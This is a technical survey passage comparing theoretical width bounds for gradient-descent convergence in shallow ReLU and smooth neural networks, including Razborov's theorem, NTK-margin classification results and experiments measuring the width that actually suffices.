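Razborov lowers the required width for ReLU to the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, up to logarithms. The previous argument counts each input separately, as though the same movement of the weights could have its full effect on every input. This is impossible for random inputs, because when a weight vector moves by a distance ℓ, its weighted sums on d nearly orthogonal inputs change by amounts whose squares add up to only about ℓ². To switch neurons for all d inputs, the weights must therefore move about d times as much in total squared distance as for one input.

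Among the d inputs for which the most neurons switch, let s be the smallest number of switches. By the same reasoning as before, the switches for these d inputs require a total squared movement of order d·s³/m². The available total is of order n, so s/m is at most about (n/(dm))^(1/3). This also bounds the fraction of neurons that switch for every other input, and it is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of d^(1/3).

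For the inputs outside the group, ‖X‖² is at most about n/d, and J stays close to its initial value if (n/d)·(n/(dm))^(1/3) is small, which requires m to be well above n⁴/d⁴. Inside the group, the share of switching neurons may be as large as (n/m)^(1/3). But a matrix of only d random inputs has a spectral norm of order one, so this share only needs to be small, which requires m to be well above n. Razborov describes the two conditions as ruling out two ways of leaving the lazy regime, either through very many switches overall or through a smaller number concentrated on a few inputs.

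In the running example both conditions give 10,000 neurons, because d equals n^(3/4). In higher dimensions the condition m > n requires more neurons, and Razborov's theorem then reaches the first of Lee's two targets for random inputs. In lower dimensions the n⁴/d⁴ condition requires more. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, it gives 10⁸ neurons, compared with 10¹⁰ from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. For 50,000 random inputs with 2,352 coordinates, as many as the cropped CIFAR10 images have, it gives about 200,000 neurons, compared with 22 by the parameter count.

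The proof needs m > n because it cannot rule out that, for the worst d inputs, a large share of the neurons switches. The rank of the kernel does not impose this condition, since the hidden layer has m·d weights and the kernel matrix can have full rank with far fewer than n neurons. Razborov calls relaxing the condition a significant goal and notes that all previous work on the benchmark needs it too.

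Razborov's theorem allows a smaller width but needs more steps. With the output scaled by 1/√m, it requires a step size below about d/(nm), so the number of steps is of order (nm/d)·log(1/ε). Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need only on the order of (n/d)·log(1/ε). With the example's 10,000 neurons, the first bound gives about 100,000 steps and the second about 10, before multiplying by the logarithm.

### A proof in two halves

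Randomness is hard to handle in these proofs because the weights during training depend on the inputs, the starting weights and the labels together. Razborov deals with this using an idea from combinatorics called quasirandomness. One part of the proof lists deterministic conditions and shows that random inputs and random starting weights satisfy all of them with overwhelming probability. The other part relies only on those conditions and uses no probability.

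The most important statements for the hidden layer are the following, up to constants and logarithms.

| Statement about the inputs or the starting weights | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Any two inputs have an inner product of at most 1/√d in size | Keeps λ0 of constant order |
| Any k of the inputs form a matrix whose squared spectral norm is at most 1 + k/d | Stops the weights from reusing one movement for d inputs, and makes the worst d inputs harmless |
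| For every input and every R, at most mR + 1 neurons start within R of the switching boundary | Puts a price on each switch |
| The smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel is of constant order, even after the removal of any small set of neurons | Starts the decay of the error |

The second statement has to hold for every subset of the inputs, because nobody knows in advance which inputs the switches will concentrate on. Earlier proofs mostly used only the norm of the full matrix. Removing neurons in the last statement matters only if the output weights are also trained and some of them may shrink towards zero.

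Since the second half is deterministic, an adversary may pick the labels after seeing both the inputs and the starting weights, provided the labels are not too large. A set of label vectors of measure zero is excluded, so that no weighted sum falls exactly on ReLU's kink. This fits the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the choice of labels hardly affected whether training succeeded.

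The list can also help explain why a theorem fails on real data. Razborov suggests finding out which of the statements are the most problematic in practice. Photographs, for example, violate the first statement because many of them are far from orthogonal to one another.

### Training the output weights as well

Training both layers allows smaller widths in some cases, but the proofs rely on a different mechanism. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proves convergence for ReLU networks of any depth with a single wide layer, whose width is linear, quadratic or cubic in n depending on how the weights are initialized. For one hidden layer and a common initialization scale, the bound is n². Earlier results for deep networks required a width of at least n⁸ in every hidden layer.

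Nguyen's proof tracks the matrix Φ of the neurons' values on the training inputs instead of activation patterns. When the output weights train, the smallest singular value of Φ gives a lower bound on how fast the loss falls. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so Φ changes by at most ‖X‖ times the distance the hidden weights move. A neuron that switches on or off near its boundary changes its value only slightly, but its derivative jumps between 0 and 1. The hidden-layer kernel contains those derivatives, so switches are a much bigger problem for the proof when only the hidden layer trains.

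Polaczyk and Cyranka lower the required width to n^1.25 with the same mechanism and a sharper estimate of how the loss and the movement of the weights limit each other. They use the LeCun initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its neuron, so the output weights start at a size of about 1/√m. Small output weights make the hidden layer's gradients small, so the n rows of Φ stay independent. For SGD, the result is subject to the step-size limitation described earlier.

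In this argument, the output layer fits the data, and the movement of the hidden weights is a disturbance that must be kept small. This is close to solving the least-squares problem that remains when the hidden layer is frozen, so the argument also needs at least n neurons. It does little to explain why training the hidden weights alone works.

When Polaczyk and Cyranka train only the hidden layer, they have to go back to counting switches, using two lemmas from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. Their method then needs n⁵/d⁴ neurons, which is 10⁸ in the example, compared with 10⁵ when both layers are trained. They note that this method is simpler but slightly less efficient than the proof that gives n⁴/d³. It needs n/d times as many neurons.

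Razborov's theorem connects the two settings by giving each layer its own step size. If the output layer's step is at most about m/n times the hidden layer's, a width of the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ is enough, as with a frozen output layer. This case includes ordinary gradient descent, where the steps are equal. If the output layer's step is more than about 1 + n/d times the hidden layer's, the hidden layer is then nearly frozen by comparison, and a width slightly above n is enough in any dimension. For the LeCun initialisation, Razborov derives a width of the larger of n and n²/d.

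This proof must also control the output weights, since a neuron whose output weight grows could do much damage by switching. Under gradient flow, a neuron's squared output weight and the squared length of its hidden weight vector grow or shrink together, in a ratio fixed by the step sizes. Razborov shows that a neuron that switches for many inputs in a single step must have had a very short hidden weight vector, and therefore a small output weight. This problem does not arise when the output layer is frozen.

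### Smooth activations at linear width

Results for smooth activations are stronger and came earlier. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) proves that a single layer of width n is enough for gradient descent to reach zero training error at a geometric rate. The other layers can have constant widths, as long as the network narrows towards the output. The proof does not cover ReLU, because ReLU's derivative is discontinuous and can be zero, while the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in the proof requires a slope bounded away from zero. Polaczyk and Cyranka list two more results with linear scaling for smooth activations, by Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) and, for SGD, by Liu and colleagues (2022).

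Convergence guarantees with width linear in the number of samples n are harder to get with standard starting weights. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) shows that about n^1.5 parameters are enough to reach zero training error with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The linear results it compares against train only the last layer.

None of these theorems covers training only the hidden layer. For that case, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's n²/d width bound is linear in n when d is of the same order as n. If n is smaller than d, they require m to exceed a multiple of n.

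### The bounds side by side

The last column is for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

| Result | Activation | Assumption on the data | Algorithm | Layers trained | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | No two inputs parallel, λ0 constant | Gradient descent | Hidden | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | λ0 constant | Gradient descent | Hidden | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
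| Song and Yang | ReLU | Random on the sphere | Gradient descent | Hidden | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | ReLU | Random on the sphere, d between √n and n | SGD, small steps | Hidden | n⁵/d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | Random on the sphere, n between d and c·d² | Gradient descent | Hidden | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Smooth | Random on the sphere, n between d and c·d² | Gradient descent, SGD | Hidden | n²/d | 10⁵ |
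| Razborov | ReLU | Random on the sphere | Gradient descent | Hidden | Larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Nguyen | ReLU | Random, light-tailed | Gradient descent | Both | n² | 10⁸ |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization* | Smooth | Conditions on the starting weights | Gradient descent | Both | n^1.5 (parameters) | 10⁶ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | ReLU | Random, light-tailed | SGD, small steps | Both | n^1.25 | 10⁵ |
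| Razborov, LeCun initialisation | ReLU | Random on the sphere | Gradient descent | Both | Larger of n and n²/d | 10⁵ |
| Parameter count (a fit exists) | ReLU | Inputs in general position | None | Hidden | n/d | 10 |

The constants that the table leaves out can be enormous. For the 16 inputs of the earlier worked example, n⁴ is only 65,536, but the proof needed about 2·10¹² neurons. Part of the difference is the factor 1/λ0⁴, which was 160,000. The table shows fairly well how the requirements grow, but it is a poor guide to the width any of these proofs would need for an actual data set.

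Some recent results need very few neurons because they restrict the data or the labels. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows that gradient flow reaches a global minimum with about log n neurons if d is of order n². In that many dimensions, the inputs are almost orthogonal and a single neuron has more weights than there are samples. The paper leaves open the case where d is proportional to n. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a network with two hidden neurons learns a linear function from a number of samples proportional to d. This result does not cover arbitrary labels.

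### More samples at the same width

The same bounds also show how many samples each guarantee covers at a given width. For a network with a million hidden neurons and inputs in 1,000 dimensions, each guarantee for training only the hidden layer stops applying at a different number of random samples.

| Guarantee | Largest n it covers |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 10 |
| Song and Yang | 1,000 |
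| Polaczyk and Cyranka | 4,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, ReLU | 5,600 |
| Razborov | 32,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, smooth | 32,000 |
| Parameter count | 1,000,000,000 |

When n exceeds one of these values, the proof can no longer rule out that too many neurons switch, but training itself need not change. In small experiments, gradient descent still succeeds at values of n well beyond those the theorems cover.

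With real data the guarantees run out sooner than the table suggests, because near-duplicate samples make λ0 small.

The last row is a different kind of limit, because beyond it almost no choice of labels can be fit exactly. Between 32,000 and a billion samples, exact fits may well exist and gradient descent may well find them, but no theorem in the table covers that range for a network with a frozen output layer.

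## Classification with a margin, where width can stay small

Under the squared loss, training succeeds only if the network reproduces n given numbers. Classification with labels +1 and −1 is less demanding, because each prediction only needs the correct sign, meaning that the score z_i = y_i f(x_i) is positive. If the labels follow the sign of a linear function w·x, two neurons classify any number of examples correctly, because w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x).

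Training usually minimises a loss that falls as the score z rises, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is cross-entropy for two classes, or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). The logistic loss never reaches zero, so in this section zero training error means that the network misclassifies no training example. For instance, if every score equals 1, every example is classified correctly but the average logistic loss is still 0.31. An average logistic loss below (ln 2)/n guarantees zero training error, because a single misclassified example would contribute at least (ln 2)/n to the average.

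### Two margins

Inputs of length one have a linear margin γ0 if some unit vector u satisfies y_i(u·x_i) ≥ γ0 for every i. All the inputs then lie on the correct side of a hyperplane, at a distance of at least γ0.

Many data sets have no such hyperplane. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replace each input by its NTK features, the gradient of f(x) with respect to the hidden weights at the start of training. In the infinite-width limit, a separator is a rule v that assigns to every possible starting weight vector w a displacement v(w) of length at most one. The data have NTK margin γ if some rule satisfies, for every i,

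y_i · E[ v(w)·x_i 1{w·x_i > 0} ] ≥ γ,

where the average is over standard normal w. If each neuron moves by (s/√m)·a_r·v(w_r) from its starting point and none switches on or off, every score rises by about sγ or more. Linearly separable data have an NTK margin of at least γ0/2, because the constant rule v(w) = u works and a random neuron is on for half of all inputs.

The kernel H∞ limits the margin. For any non-negative weights q_i that add up to 1, the weighted average of the n inequalities and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

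γ ≤ √( Σ_ij q_i q_j y_i y_j H∞_ij ).

Two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radian with opposite labels therefore keep γ below 0.096. If they have the same label, they need not reduce the margin, but they still make λ0 tiny because λ0 depends only on the inputs.

### Linearly separable data

In *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) train only the hidden layer, using the hinge loss and one example per step. Their activation is leaky ReLU, max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1, so a neuron still responds with slope α when its input is negative. The output weights all have the same size, and half are positive and half negative. They prove that SGD reaches a hinge loss of exactly zero after a limited number of updates.

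The proof adapts the classical argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm that learns a linear classifier. Take output weights ±1/√m and hidden weights that start at zero. Let W* be the weight matrix in which every neuron with a positive output weight has the vector u/γ0 and every other neuron has −u/γ0. An update happens only when the drawn example has a score below 1. It has two effects:

- The inner product of the hidden weights with W* grows by at least ηα√m, because every neuron moves towards its counterpart in W*.
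- The squared length of the hidden weights grows by at most 2η + η². The first term is small because the score was below 1.

After t updates, the inner product is at least ηα√m·t, but it cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Since W* has length √m/γ0,

ηα√m·t ≤ (√m/γ0) · √(t(2η + η²)), and so t ≤ (1 + 2/η)/(α²γ0²).

The factor √m cancels, so the bound on the number of SGD updates does not depend on the width m. With γ0 = 0.1, α = ½ and η = 1, SGD makes at most 1,200 updates.

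The bound is on the number of updates, so SGD may also draw many examples that change nothing. A correctly classified example still triggers an update if its score is between 0 and 1. The width appears in the general theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues, but drops out when they choose output weights of size 1/√m and starting weight vectors no longer than 1/√m. With the standard normal starting weights used by Du and colleagues, each weight vector has length about √d, and the formula in the theorem gains a term of order √(dm)/(ηαγ0), which grows with the width.

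For plain ReLU, α is zero and the argument fails. Brutzkus and colleagues show that every linearly separable training set then has a local minimum with an average hinge loss above ½, at any width. They also analyze the case where the inputs are the d coordinate vectors, all with label +1. In this case, SGD fails exactly when some input activates none of the positive-output neurons at initialization. For d = 1,000, SGD fails with probability at least 99% if there are 7 or fewer positive-output neurons, and succeeds with probability at least 99% if there are 18 or more. The required width grows only like log d. In *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, Wang (2018) adds random noise to SGD and proves that it then escapes the bad local minima for a ReLU network of any width.

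A linear classifier could correctly classify all of these data sets, as Brutzkus and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the setting to test whether a large network overfits. The starting weights and the few examples that triggered updates determine the trained network, so its error on new inputs is at most of order (number of updates)·(log n)/n, regardless of width.

### Clustered data

*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) allows classes that no hyperplane separates. Each of K classes consists of l clusters, clusters from different classes are at least Δ apart, and each cluster has diameter at most Δ/(8l). Minibatch SGD trains the hidden layer of a ReLU network on the cross-entropy loss. A width polynomial in K, l, 1/Δ and 1/ε, with no dependence on the input dimension, is enough for the network to misclassify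 a new example with probability at most ε.

The proof in the paper's appendix gives an explicit width m of K²⁰l²⁰/(Δ¹²ε²⁴), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the target error multiplies the required width by about 17 million. The width must be this large because the proof requires training to finish while most activation patterns are still as they were at the start. Let g = Δ³ε⁶/(K⁵l⁵). While the error is above ε, each step lowers the loss by at least about ηmg, so training needs about 1/(ηmg) steps. Each neuron moves by up to about η per step, and the starting weighted sums are typically only about 1/√m in size, so most patterns stay unchanged for about g/(η√m) steps. Training finishes in time if √m ≥ 1/g², which gives the width 1/g⁴.

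Li and Liang also cover arbitrary labels by treating each training example as its own cluster. To classify all n examples correctly, the error must fall below 1/n. With n clusters, two classes and a fixed distance between examples, the width formula then grows like n⁴⁴.

### Polylogarithmic width

Ji and Telgarsky remove the polynomial dependence on 1/ε, and on n as well. Their network is the frozen ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with the logistic loss and full gradient descent. For data with NTK margin γ, a target loss ε and a failure parameter δ, let

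B = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)).

If m ≥ 4096·B²/γ⁶ and the step size η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the training loss, averaged over the first 2B²/(ηε) steps, is at most ε. This width bound grows only polylogarithmically in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it grows like 1/γ⁸ as the margin γ shrinks.

The proof compares training with a fixed target, the starting weights moved a distance of at most B along the separating direction. There the linearised network has a loss of at most ε/4. Each gradient step satisfies

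η · (current loss) ≤ D_t² − D_(t+1)² + 2η · (loss at the target),

where D_t is the distance from the weights to the target at step t. Summed over T steps, the distances cancel except for the first, which is at most B. The average loss is therefore at most B²/(ηT) + ε/2, which equals ε at T = 2B²/(ηε).

The target keeps its low loss only if few neurons switch. Under the logistic loss, an example's gradient shrinks as its score grows, and Ji and Telgarsky use this to show that no neuron moves further than ρ = 4B/(γ√m). This distance grows only with log(1/ε), although the number of steps grows like 1/ε. For a given input, about a fraction ρ of the neurons start close enough to a boundary to switch. Each has a starting weighted sum of size at most ρ, so together they can change the score by about √m·ρ² = 4Bρ/γ. The margin contributes Bγ to the score, so ρ must be a small multiple of γ² to keep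 this change small in comparison. Setting ρ = γ²/16 gives exactly the width 4096·B²/γ⁶.

The estimates in this argument apply to one example at a time, and requiring them to hold for all n examples at once adds only a logarithmic dependence on n. The argument needs a single direction in weight space that keeps raising all n scores, whereas the squared-loss proofs must keep an n-by-n matrix invertible so that the network can correct errors in every direction.

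In exchange, convergence is slower, with the number of steps growing like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). Getting every training label right requires ε below (ln 2)/n. For n = 10,000, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and η = 1, the formulas give about 13 billion steps and about 2·10¹⁵ neurons.

Ji and Telgarsky also bound the error on new inputs when the whole data distribution has margin γ. Up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent reaches a test error of ε with 1/(γ⁴ε²) samples and 1/(γ²ε) steps. SGD that draws a fresh example at each step needs only 1/(γ²ε) samples, and its width requirement does not contain n.

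### The noisy 2-XOR example

In the noisy 2-XOR distribution, the first two coordinates of an input are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and scaling by 1/√(d−1) gives every input length one. No hyperplane separates the classes, because both are symmetric around zero in the first two coordinates.

Ji and Telgarsky construct a separator by giving each neuron a unit displacement along the axis of whichever of its first two starting weights is larger in absolute value. The displacement is away from zero if that weight is the first and towards zero if it is the second. A neuron is slightly more likely to be on for an input that its larger weight points towards, so the displacements do not cancel completely. This imbalance is of order 1/√d and the relevant input coordinate is about 1/√d in size, so the margin is of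 order 1/d. The proven bound is γ ≥ 1/(60d).

The distribution has 2^d possible inputs, so n can be exponential in d while 1/γ grows only like log n. Ji and Telgarsky show that for d ≥ 20 and at most √(d−2)/4 neurons, with probability ½ the starting features cannot separate even four of the inputs. This kind of proof therefore needs a width of at least about 1/√γ, which is far below the 1/γ⁸ that their theorem requires.

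### When the margin shrinks

A fixed margin is a strong assumption. With random labels, setting q_i = 1/n in the upper bound on γ gives an expected value of 1/(2n) under the root, so the margin is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. (Ji and Telgarsky state a smaller cap, 1/√(20n), but for n orthogonal inputs the best separator has a margin of 1/√(2n) under every labelling, so their cap is right only in order of magnitude.) With a margin of order 1/√n, the width 1/γ⁸ is of order n⁴.

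Ji and Telgarsky show that the margin γ is positive for any labels if no two inputs are parallel. Their argument gives γ ≥ λ0/n, and a margin of λ0/n would raise the required width to (n/λ0)⁸. For arbitrary labels, their theorem is therefore no better than the squared-loss results.

The table gives the formula's values for δ = ε = 0.01, with γ set to γ0/2 for linearly separable data and to the proven lower bound on the margin for 2-XOR.

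| Data | NTK margin γ | Width for n = 10⁴ | Width for n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear margin 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.7·10¹¹ | 6.5·10¹¹ |
| Linear margin 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.7·10¹⁴ | 9.9·10¹⁴ |
| Noisy 2-XOR, d = 20 | 1/1,200 | 3.7·10³¹ | 4.3·10³¹ |
| Random labels | at most √(5/n) | at least 1.4·10²⁰ | at least 1.6·10²⁸ |

In the first three rows, increasing the number of samples a hundredfold raises the width by about 14%. The width is still enormous, so "small" refers to its growth with n, not its size. With random labels, the same increase in samples raises the width by a factor of a hundred million. Some growth is unavoidable there, because Montanari and Zhong's count implies that a network needs roughly n/d neurons to classify random labels with a reasonable margin.

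### Deeper networks and current rates

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends the polylogarithmic-width guarantee to ReLU networks of any depth L and allows the separator to misclassify a small share of the training data. The paper also covers the case where we know only that examples from different classes are some distance apart, which includes data with random labels, but the required width then rises to order n¹².

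For smooth activations, the guarantee in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) needs a width of order (1/γ)^(6L+4), which grows exponentially with the depth L. For ReLU, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithms, is enough for the average training loss after T steps to be of order 1/(γ²T). The paper also proves a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), which is the best possible dependence on n and γ up to logarithms. This second result needs a width n³d times larger, and the paper leaves open whether a width polylogarithmic in n would be enough.

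*Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the 1/(γ²n) rate for one hidden layer at a width of order 1/γ⁸. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem has the same exponent, which seems far from necessary in practice. Li and colleagues trained a network of only 128 neurons on noisy 2-XOR data and measured a test error of about 0.15·d²/n, which matches the predicted dependence on n and d. For d = 6 and n = 64, Ji and Telgarsky's formula would require about 10²⁷ neurons.

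Ji and Telgarsky left open whether regression allows similarly small widths. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves optimal test-error rates for regression with deep ReLU networks, but still at a width polynomial in n.

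## What experiments show about the width that suffices

Based on the parameter count, a network with about 10 hidden neurons can fit 200 random inputs in 20 dimensions. The best guarantee for training only the hidden layer of a ReLU network requires about 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Several groups have trained small networks to find the width at which gradient descent starts to succeed, and on random data it is close to the parameter-count estimate.

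### Success begins near the parameter count

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi drew n inputs from the unit sphere and gave each an independent standard normal label, unrelated to the input. They froze the output weights at balanced signs and trained the hidden weights by full gradient descent, with a step size of 0.15 for softplus and 0.1 for ReLU. They used n = 100 and n = 200, varied the width m and the dimension d up to 25, and ran 10 trials for each pair of m and d. They counted a run as a success if the length of the residual fell below 0.0025 times the length of the label vector within 15,000 steps.

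The border between failure and success ran close to the curve m·d = n, which for 100 samples in 25 dimensions means a width of 4. With 200 samples the border was sharper and closer to the curve. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest that on random data it may be enough to have slightly more weights than samples, by some fixed percentage. For ReLU, fits hardly ever exist below the curve, so gradient descent came close to the best any training method could do.

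If anything, the step limit makes this estimate slightly pessimistic, because runs that were still improving after 15,000 steps counted as failures and convergence tends to be slow near the border. The small size of the networks is a bigger limitation, since the largest had 625 trainable weights.

The inputs were also easy, because random points on a sphere are rarely close to one another. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that the border could be elsewhere for worst-case data. Real data can contain near-duplicates with different labels, but this experiment has almost none.

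### Training one layer or both

Polaczyk and Cyranka used the same success criterion in their full-batch experiment on 200 random inputs, half labeled +1 and half −1. They allowed 50,000 steps and compared training only the hidden layer with training both layers.

Success rates showed no visible difference between training only the hidden layer and training both layers. In both cases, a width of about n/d seemed to be enough, as expected from counting parameters. For n = 200 and d = 20, Polaczyk and Cyranka's own bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, require about 750 neurons when both layers are trained and 2 million when only the hidden layer is. Since the success rates were similar, the gap between the bounds at these sizes comes from the proofs rather than the training.

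The two kinds of training differed in how many inputs ended exactly on a neuron's switching boundary. In both, this number stayed within a narrow range, which depended on the width, while the loss went to zero. Polaczyk and Cyranka interpret the end points as corners where several activation regions meet, and know of no explanation for why descent tends to end there.

The activation patterns settled only at the end of training. Polaczyk and Cyranka also applied the lazy-training test of Chizat and colleagues, and the networks failed it. In each step, the relative change in the derivatives of the predictions was about ten times the relative change in the loss, whereas lazy training requires the relative change in the loss to be much larger. For ReLU, the derivatives change whenever a neuron switches, so neurons that hover at a boundary may inflate this ratio. Even so, these networks reached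 a near-perfect fit without meeting the condition the proofs rely on.

### How far the kernel drifts

Razborov measured how much the kernel changes in successful runs. The inputs were random points in 100 dimensions, the output weights were frozen random signs, and the labels were Gaussian, on the same scale as the network's outputs. The widths were 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and the number of samples ranged from 100 to 1,000, with 10 runs of full gradient descent for each combination.

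A run counted as a failure if the error rose in any single step, and as a success only if the length of the residual fell below 0.001, which required cutting the loss by a factor of at least 10¹⁰. All of the more than 1,600 runs succeeded.

Runs with 900 or more samples and a width of 500 or 1,000 first needed a smaller step size. The fixed-kernel calculation explains this at width 500, where Razborov's default step size corresponds to η = 0.5 for a network with the factor 1/√m. For 900 random inputs in 100 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of H∞ is about 4.25, so descent on the fixed kernel becomes unstable above 2/4.25, or about 0.47. For 800 inputs the limit is about 0.51, just above the default. Overshoot therefore explains the problem without a spurious minimum.

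Razborov then kept the width at 100 and increased the number of samples to 5,000, half the number of trainable weights. Every run converged again. The table gives averages.

| Samples | Runs | Smallest kernel eigenvalue, end relative to start | Neuron–input pairs that switched at least once | Distance moved by the hidden weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.73 | 23% | 80 | 1,859 |
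| 2,000 | 10 | 0.64 | 30% | 131 | 3,581 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.56 | 34% | 189 | 6,689 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.49 | 37% | 252 | 11,984 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.36 | 42% | 361 | 28,217 |

A weight matrix of this size with standard normal entries has a length of about 100. At 5,000 samples the weights moved more than three times that distance, and the smallest eigenvalue fell well below half its starting value, the level the proofs try to keep it above. It stayed positive, however, which was enough for training to succeed. Training on five times as many samples took 15 times as many steps. The last row comes from a single run.

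Razborov computed the eigenvalue only at the start and end of most runs, because the calculation takes a lot of compute. In the few runs with measurements throughout, it never fell and then rose again.

In the proofs' account of how width helps, the hidden weights as a whole move a distance that is nearly independent of the width. The same data match this prediction, since with 100 samples the distance was about 18 at every width from 100 to 1,000.

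The share of switched pairs depends almost entirely on the ratio n/(m·d). At a ratio of 0.01, it was 8.1% for 100 samples at width 100 and 7.6% for 1,000 samples at width 1,000. At a ratio of 0.05, it was 17% both for 500 samples at width 100 and for 1,000 samples at width 200. Razborov's proof bounds this share by roughly the cube root of the same ratio. That bound is two to three times too high at these sizes, so most of the proof's slack must come from elsewhere. Razborov calls the bounds on how far the weights move "hopelessly pessimistic".

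The next table compares widths at which training succeeded with the widths that the guarantees ask for, again without constants and logarithms.

| Experiment | Width that worked | Parameter count n/d | Razborov's theorem | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 200, d = 20 | A little over 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| n = 1,000, d = 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
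| n = 5,000, d = 100 | 100 | 50 | 6,250,000 | 625,000,000 |

On random inputs with random labels, the sufficient widths in the theorems are therefore far from necessary, and the gap widens as n grows.

All these runs used the squared loss, and the kernel can behave differently under the cross-entropy loss. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) describes an experiment with a fully connected network 2,000 neurons wide and six inputs, spaced evenly on a circle and labelled alternately. The network's outputs on these inputs kept growing, and the kernel drifted further and further from its starting value. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep moving even after the network classifies every example correctly, and a width that keeps the kernel near its starting value for any fixed number of steps cannot do so indefinitely.

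### When one sample carries all the error

The guarantees for the squared loss cover arbitrary labels, but random labels spread the initial error evenly over the samples. Razborov also tried three less even initial errors at width 100. One pointed along the starting kernel's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the slowest direction for that kernel, and another lay in a direction where the kernel acts strongly. Neither behaved noticeably differently from random labels.

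The third choice put the entire initial error on one sample, with the same total size as before. With 1,000 samples, 19 of 20 runs converged, but with 2,000, all 10 failed, even after Razborov cut the step size by a factor of ten. In another experiment, a further cut did not help.

This case is hard because, with the 1/√m scaling, the prediction on that one sample has to change by √n, which is about 45 for 2,000 samples. If all active neurons contribute equally, each neuron's weighted sum must move by 2√(n/m), or about 9, from a typical starting size of 1. Neurons pushed downwards switch off for this sample almost at once, so the rest have to move even further, which disturbs the predictions on all the other samples. Razborov's proof requires m to exceed n to prevent large changes concentrated on a few inputs, but here m was 20 times smaller than n.

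The failure was probably not due to a lack of capacity. The construction by Bubeck and colleagues, which gives every neuron a bias, fits 2,000 such points with 80 neurons, and this network had 100. However, the stopping rule ended each run at the first rise in the error, and a run might have recovered afterwards. Razborov did not pursue the effect further. This is the only case in these hidden-layer-only experiments where the network had comfortably more weights than samples and training failed every time. Slightly more weights than samples may therefore suffice for typical labels but not for the arbitrary labels that the theorems allow.

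### Larger networks, real images and SGD

Newer experiments train all the layers, so they give only indirect evidence about networks where only the hidden layer is trained. They suggest that the border falls below the parameter count as networks get wider.

The experiments in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* trained both layers by full gradient descent on random inputs in 100 dimensions. The networks had about 39 neurons, or 3,900 hidden weights, and each number of samples was tested in 25 runs. Training almost always succeeded with up to 2,900 samples and almost never with 3,100 or more. In the failed runs, the loss still fell to around 0.6% of its starting value.

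At a fixed width of 30, the largest number of samples that training could fit grew in proportion to d. At a fixed dimension of 30, with widths from 50 to 400, it grew more slowly than the width, but it was unclear from the measurements whether it grew as a slow power or a logarithm. If that trend continues, doubling the width, and with it the number of weights, less than doubles the number of samples that training can fit. The starting weights were also unusual, since every output weight had to be at least as large as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector. The time limit may also have affected the results. It grew only slightly faster than √(n·m), whereas in Razborov's runs at width 100 the number of steps grew much faster than the number of samples as n approached m·d.

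Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) report the largest measurements on real data in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*. They trained mostly with SGD. They trained each network on a small set until it classified every example correctly, then started again from new random weights with a larger set. They took the largest set a network could fit as its measured capacity. Before counting a failure, they repeated the run with three other random seeds. They also checked that training had stopped at a minimum, with a tiny gradient, a stable loss and no direction of negative curvature.

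With random labels on images, the number of samples that fully connected and convolutional networks could fit seemed to grow in proportion to their number of parameters, but it was significantly below the limit of one sample per weight found in the small experiments. Images resemble one another much more than random points on a sphere do, which could explain part of the difference. These networks also differ from the frozen model in their loss and in which layers they train, so we cannot isolate the cause from this comparison.

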